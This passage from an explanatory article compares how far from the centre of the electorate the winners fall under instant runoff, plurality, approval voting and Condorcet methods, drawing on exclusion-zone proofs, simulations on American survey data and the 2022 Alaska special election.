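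A lopsided field can reverse the order. With candidates at .50, .60 and .90, the one at .50 gets 55% of first choices and wins under plurality and instant runoff. Under the above-average rule, the candidate at .60 wins with 80% approval to 65% for the one at .50, because voters on the left find .60 acceptable compared with .90. Above-average approval favours the candidate in the middle of the field, who may not be the one closest to the middle of the electorate.

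### Instant runoff's exclusion zone

In *The Moderating Effect of Instant Runoff Voting*, Kiran Tomlinson, Johan Ugander and Jon Kleinberg prove that instant runoff cannot elect a candidate too far from the centre when a sufficiently moderate one is running. If any candidate stands inside a central interval, which they call an **exclusion zone**, the winner comes from inside it. For voters spread evenly along a line from 0 to 1, the zone runs from 1/6 to 5/6.

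The proof resembles Morton's argument about candidates with a third of first choices:

- Suppose the count has reached a point where only one candidate, x, remains inside the zone. If all the remaining rivals are on one side of x, then x has a majority and wins.
- Otherwise, x's nearest rivals stand below 1/6 and above 5/6, so they are more than 2/3 apart. The voters closest to x fill half of that gap, which is more than a third of the electorate.
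- The last of three or more candidates can't have more than a third of the ballots, so x survives until only two remain.
- In the final count, x is nearer the median than the other finalist and wins.

If several candidates start inside the zone, either one of them wins or the eliminations eventually leave just one, and the argument applies.

The zone can't be any smaller. With candidates at .20, .50 and .80, the median candidate gets 30% of first choices, against 35% for each rival, and is eliminated. If voters are distributed symmetrically about the centre and are at least as dense there as further out, the zone can still cover the middle two thirds of the electorate.

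This zone excludes only the outer sixth at each end, and all the candidates in the three-winner example stand inside it. The theorem rules out an extreme winner when a moderate runs, but it doesn't guarantee that the most moderate candidate wins.

Plurality has no such zone. With candidates at .10, .80 and .82, it elects the one at .10 with 45% of the vote, because the other two divide the remaining 55%. Instant runoff elects the one at .80. The general proof also relies on vote splitting, making a chosen candidate win under plurality by placing so many others along the rest of the line that each gets only a small share of the vote.

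The difference grows with the size of the field. If candidates take random positions, an instant-runoff winner can come from outside the zone only when every candidate does, a 1 in 27 chance with three candidates and 1 in 243 with five. Under plurality, as the field grows, extreme positions become as likely to win as central ones.

### Where the guarantee stops

With up to four candidates and a symmetrical electorate, the instant-runoff winner is never further from the centre than the plurality winner, but with five it can be. If the candidates are at .01, .20, .50, .80 and 1, plurality elects the one at .50 with 30%. Under instant runoff, the two outermost candidates are eliminated first, and their votes transfer to the candidates at .20 and .80, who rise to 35% each. The candidate at .50 still has 30% and is eliminated next, leaving the candidates at .20 and .80.

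The effect reverses in a sharply divided electorate. Suppose 40% of voters are between 0 and .2, 20% between .2 and .8, and 40% between .8 and 1, with each group evenly spread. If at least one candidate is below 1/3 and at least one is above 2/3, nobody between those points can win under instant runoff. The last remaining candidate in each outer third always has more than a third of the ballots, so those two meet in the final count. Tomlinson and his co-authors prove that this can happen whenever the outermost quarter of the line at each end contains more than a third of voters.

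The guarantee also depends on politics having a single dimension. Tomlinson, Ugander and Kleinberg (2025), in *Exclusion Zones of Instant Runoff Voting*, prove that if voters are spread evenly over a rectangle, or a box with more dimensions, instant runoff has no exclusion zone smaller than the whole space. They build a chain of elections. Any zone must contain the central point, because it beats every other position one on one. If another position wins in some field that includes the centre, the zone must contain that position too, and so on. They extend the chain to a position that loses to every other position one on one, so the zone must include everything.

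This result shows that extreme candidates can win in two dimensions, but not that they often do. Green-Armytage's simulations suggest that instant runoff misses the Condorcet winner less often with four dimensions than with one, so extra dimensions remove the guarantee but seem to make the centre squeeze rarer. Some political scientists find that American opinion lies close to a single line, which would make the one-dimensional theorem more relevant in the United States.

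### Does approval voting have a zone?

Tomlinson and colleagues prove that the smallest zone for a Condorcet method on a line is the median point, but leave other rules for future work. Under approval voting with evenly spread voters, the smallest zone depends on how voters decide which candidates to approve.

Suppose each voter approves every candidate within a fixed distance d, where d is less than a half. A candidate between d and 1 − d gets approvals from a stretch of voters 2d long. Anyone nearer the ends gets fewer, because part of that stretch lies beyond the end of the line. Approval voting therefore has an exclusion zone from d to 1 − d. This zone is the same as instant runoff's if d is 1/6, and narrows to between 0.4 and 0.6 if d is 0.4.

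The above-average rule can fail to elect the Condorcet winner. With one candidate at .50, one at .95 and ten at 1, even voters at the far left approve of the candidate at .95, who is slightly better for them than the average of the field. That candidate gets more than 99% approval, against about 75% for the one at .50, who would win easily under plurality or instant runoff. No real election looks like this, but the candidate at .60 won the lopsided example for the same reason. If voters followed the leader rule instead and their totals settled, they would elect the Condorcet winner, by Laslier's theorem.

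A less contrived comparison places three candidates at random positions on the line. *The Moderating Effect of Instant Runoff Voting* derives the exact spread of winners for plurality and instant runoff, and the figures in the other rows use the same set-up. The distance is a root mean square, an average that gives extra weight to large distances.

| Rule | Winner's typical distance from the centre |
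|---|---|
| Condorcet winner | .158 |
| Approval voting, above-average rule | .167 |
| Instant runoff | .170 |
| Plurality, or approval voting with one mark each | .206 |
| Approval voting with two marks each | .224 |
| A candidate drawn at random | .289 |

Approval voting ranks both second and last among the voting rules, depending on how many candidates voters approve. If each voter approves two of three candidates, everyone approves the middle one, who wins even if all three are on the same side of the electorate. So approving too many candidates can produce less central winners than approving only one. If voters approve every candidate they rate above average, the results are close to those of instant runoff and better than those of plurality, but this assumes that voters follow that rule. *Approval with Runoff* (2022) cites a 2018 study by Karine Van der Straeten and colleagues, which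 found this rule the least satisfactory of the approval thresholds they tested.

### Electorates built from American surveys

Real electorates are not evenly spread or perfectly symmetrical. *Beyond the Spoiler Effect* (Atkinson, Foley and Ganz, 2024) uses a survey of more than 50,000 Americans to model the voters of each state. It places them on a line by party loyalty, with strong Democrats at one end, strong Republicans at the other and independents in the middle. In many states, the model has two peaks with few voters between them.

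They then drew four voters at random to be the candidates, matching the four places in Alaska's final round, and had everyone rank all four by distance. Foley, summarising a draft in a post on Election Law Blog, reports that they ran 250,000 such elections per state. Condorcet winners were closer to the median voter than instant-runoff winners in every state, and the gap was much larger in the states with two peaks. Atkinson and colleagues conclude that instant runoff does worst in the polarised states where reformers most want it.

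*Ranked Choice Voting and Political Polarization* (Atkinson and Ganz, 2023) models an election with one candidate fixed at the median and one drawn from each side. Polarisation can hurt or help the centrist in this model. If moderate voters move outwards, the centrist loses first choices. If only the already extreme voters move further out, the centrist gains, because the rivals drawn from them are further from the median and more voters are closest to the centrist. When the whole electorate moves apart, the first effect is larger, and instant runoff elects the centrist less often.

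Instant runoff has an advantage in the same model, because adding a candidate at the median can improve the result but can't make it worse. If that candidate is eliminated, the winner is whichever of the other two is closer to the median, who would also have won a two-way race. Under plurality, a centrist can take enough votes from the more moderate rival that the other one wins. Atkinson and Ganz also note that instant runoff never does worse than plurality in these three-candidate races.

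### Short ballots and the shrinking gap

Those simulated voters rank everyone, always turn out and know exactly where the candidates stand. In *Candidate Moderation under Instant Runoff and Condorcet Voting*, David McCune and seven colleagues relaxed all three assumptions. They used the same survey but placed voters by how liberal or conservative they called themselves, since a strong Democrat need not be far to the left. On a line of length 1, their more realistic voters:

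- ranked only candidates within .26 of their own position, which made about a third of ballots bullet votes, as in real ranked elections
- stayed at home if no candidate stood within .14
- misjudged each candidate's position by up to .14 in either direction.

The table shows the winner's average distance from the median voter over 100,000 simulated elections per state, with four candidates and two-peaked electorates.

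| Rule | All states, ideal voters | All states, realistic voters | Michigan, ideal voters | Michigan, realistic voters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Condorcet method | .101 | .173 | .134 | .239 |
| Instant runoff | .142 | .183 | .189 | .258 |
| Plurality | .197 | .203 | .242 | .268 |

With ideal voters, Michigan's instant-runoff winners were 41% further from the median than its Condorcet winners, but with realistic voters they were 8% further. Across all the states, the gap fell from 41% to 6%.

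The gap closed because the Condorcet method's winners moved outwards by .072 on average, against .041 for instant runoff. Short ballots caused most of the Condorcet method's shift. With only the .26 limit on rankings added, the averages were .144 for the Condorcet method and .148 for instant runoff. Many partisans no longer ranked the centrist above the opposing candidate, so centrists lost head-to-head contests they would have won with complete ballots.

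The result depends on why people leave rankings blank. When voters shortened their ballots at random instead of by distance, at similar rates, instant-runoff winners were still 18% further out than Condorcet winners. The researchers acknowledge that a fixed distance limit doesn't account for voters who might rank a distant candidate just to keep out someone they intensely dislike.

The 2022 Alaska special election falls between the two models. Palin urged her supporters to rank only her, and 36% did, but Begich would still have beaten either rival head to head. If about 8,500 more of her supporters had ranked only her, Peltola would have been the Condorcet winner instead.

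Instant runoff's lead over plurality is also smaller with realistic voters. Its winners were on average 28% closer to the median than plurality's with ideal voters, but only 10% closer with realistic ones. In one set-up, plurality's winners in Delaware were the most central of any rule's.

Rules with similar averages can also pick different winners. In a version with three-peaked electorates, the winners under instant runoff and the Condorcet method in Michigan were almost equally central on average, but the two rules chose different people in about 35% of elections.

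### The missing comparison with approval voting

Neither survey-based study includes approval voting in its main comparison. The closest method in McCune and colleagues' results is Bucklin, which counts first choices and, if nobody has a majority, adds second choices, then third. With realistic voters, Bucklin's winners averaged .163 from the median, closer than those of the Condorcet method or instant runoff. Adding second choices is like having everyone approve two candidates, so this is mildly encouraging for approval voting. But approval voters each decide how many candidates to approve, whereas Bucklin counts every ballot to the same depth.

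*Electoral Systems Simulator* (Mukherjee, 2026) includes all three rules. It places honest voters and hand-picked candidates on two issues, and measures how far the winner is from the point with the smallest total distance to all voters. In the polarised scenario, 55% of voters cluster on the right and 45% on the left, with five candidates from far left to far right. Plurality and instant runoff both elect a candidate .232 from that point, while the best of the standard rules elects one .028 away. Approval voting also elects a candidate from the larger cluster.

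That result depends more on the assumed voters than on approval voting. Mukherjee's voters approve a candidate only if their distance to that candidate is within a set multiple of their distance to their favourite. One candidate stands exactly in the middle of the larger cluster, so many voters there are very close to their favourite and approve only others who are also very close. Under the above-average rule, a voter in the middle of either cluster would approve the centre candidate as well as the two on their own side, and the centre candidate would win.

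Luck can also affect the comparison when candidates are placed by hand. In another scenario, instant runoff came closer to the target than Mukherjee's own benchmark system, and Mukherjee attributes this to where the candidates happened to stand.

Darlington's simulations with random fields favoured approval voting over instant runoff, but he drew voters from a bell-shaped distribution, not a two-peaked one. A fair test for American states would run approval voting on the same survey-based electorates and random fields as the other rules, under several assumptions about how many candidates voters approve. In the three-candidate calculation, changing only that assumption moved approval voting from slightly better than instant runoff to worse than plurality.
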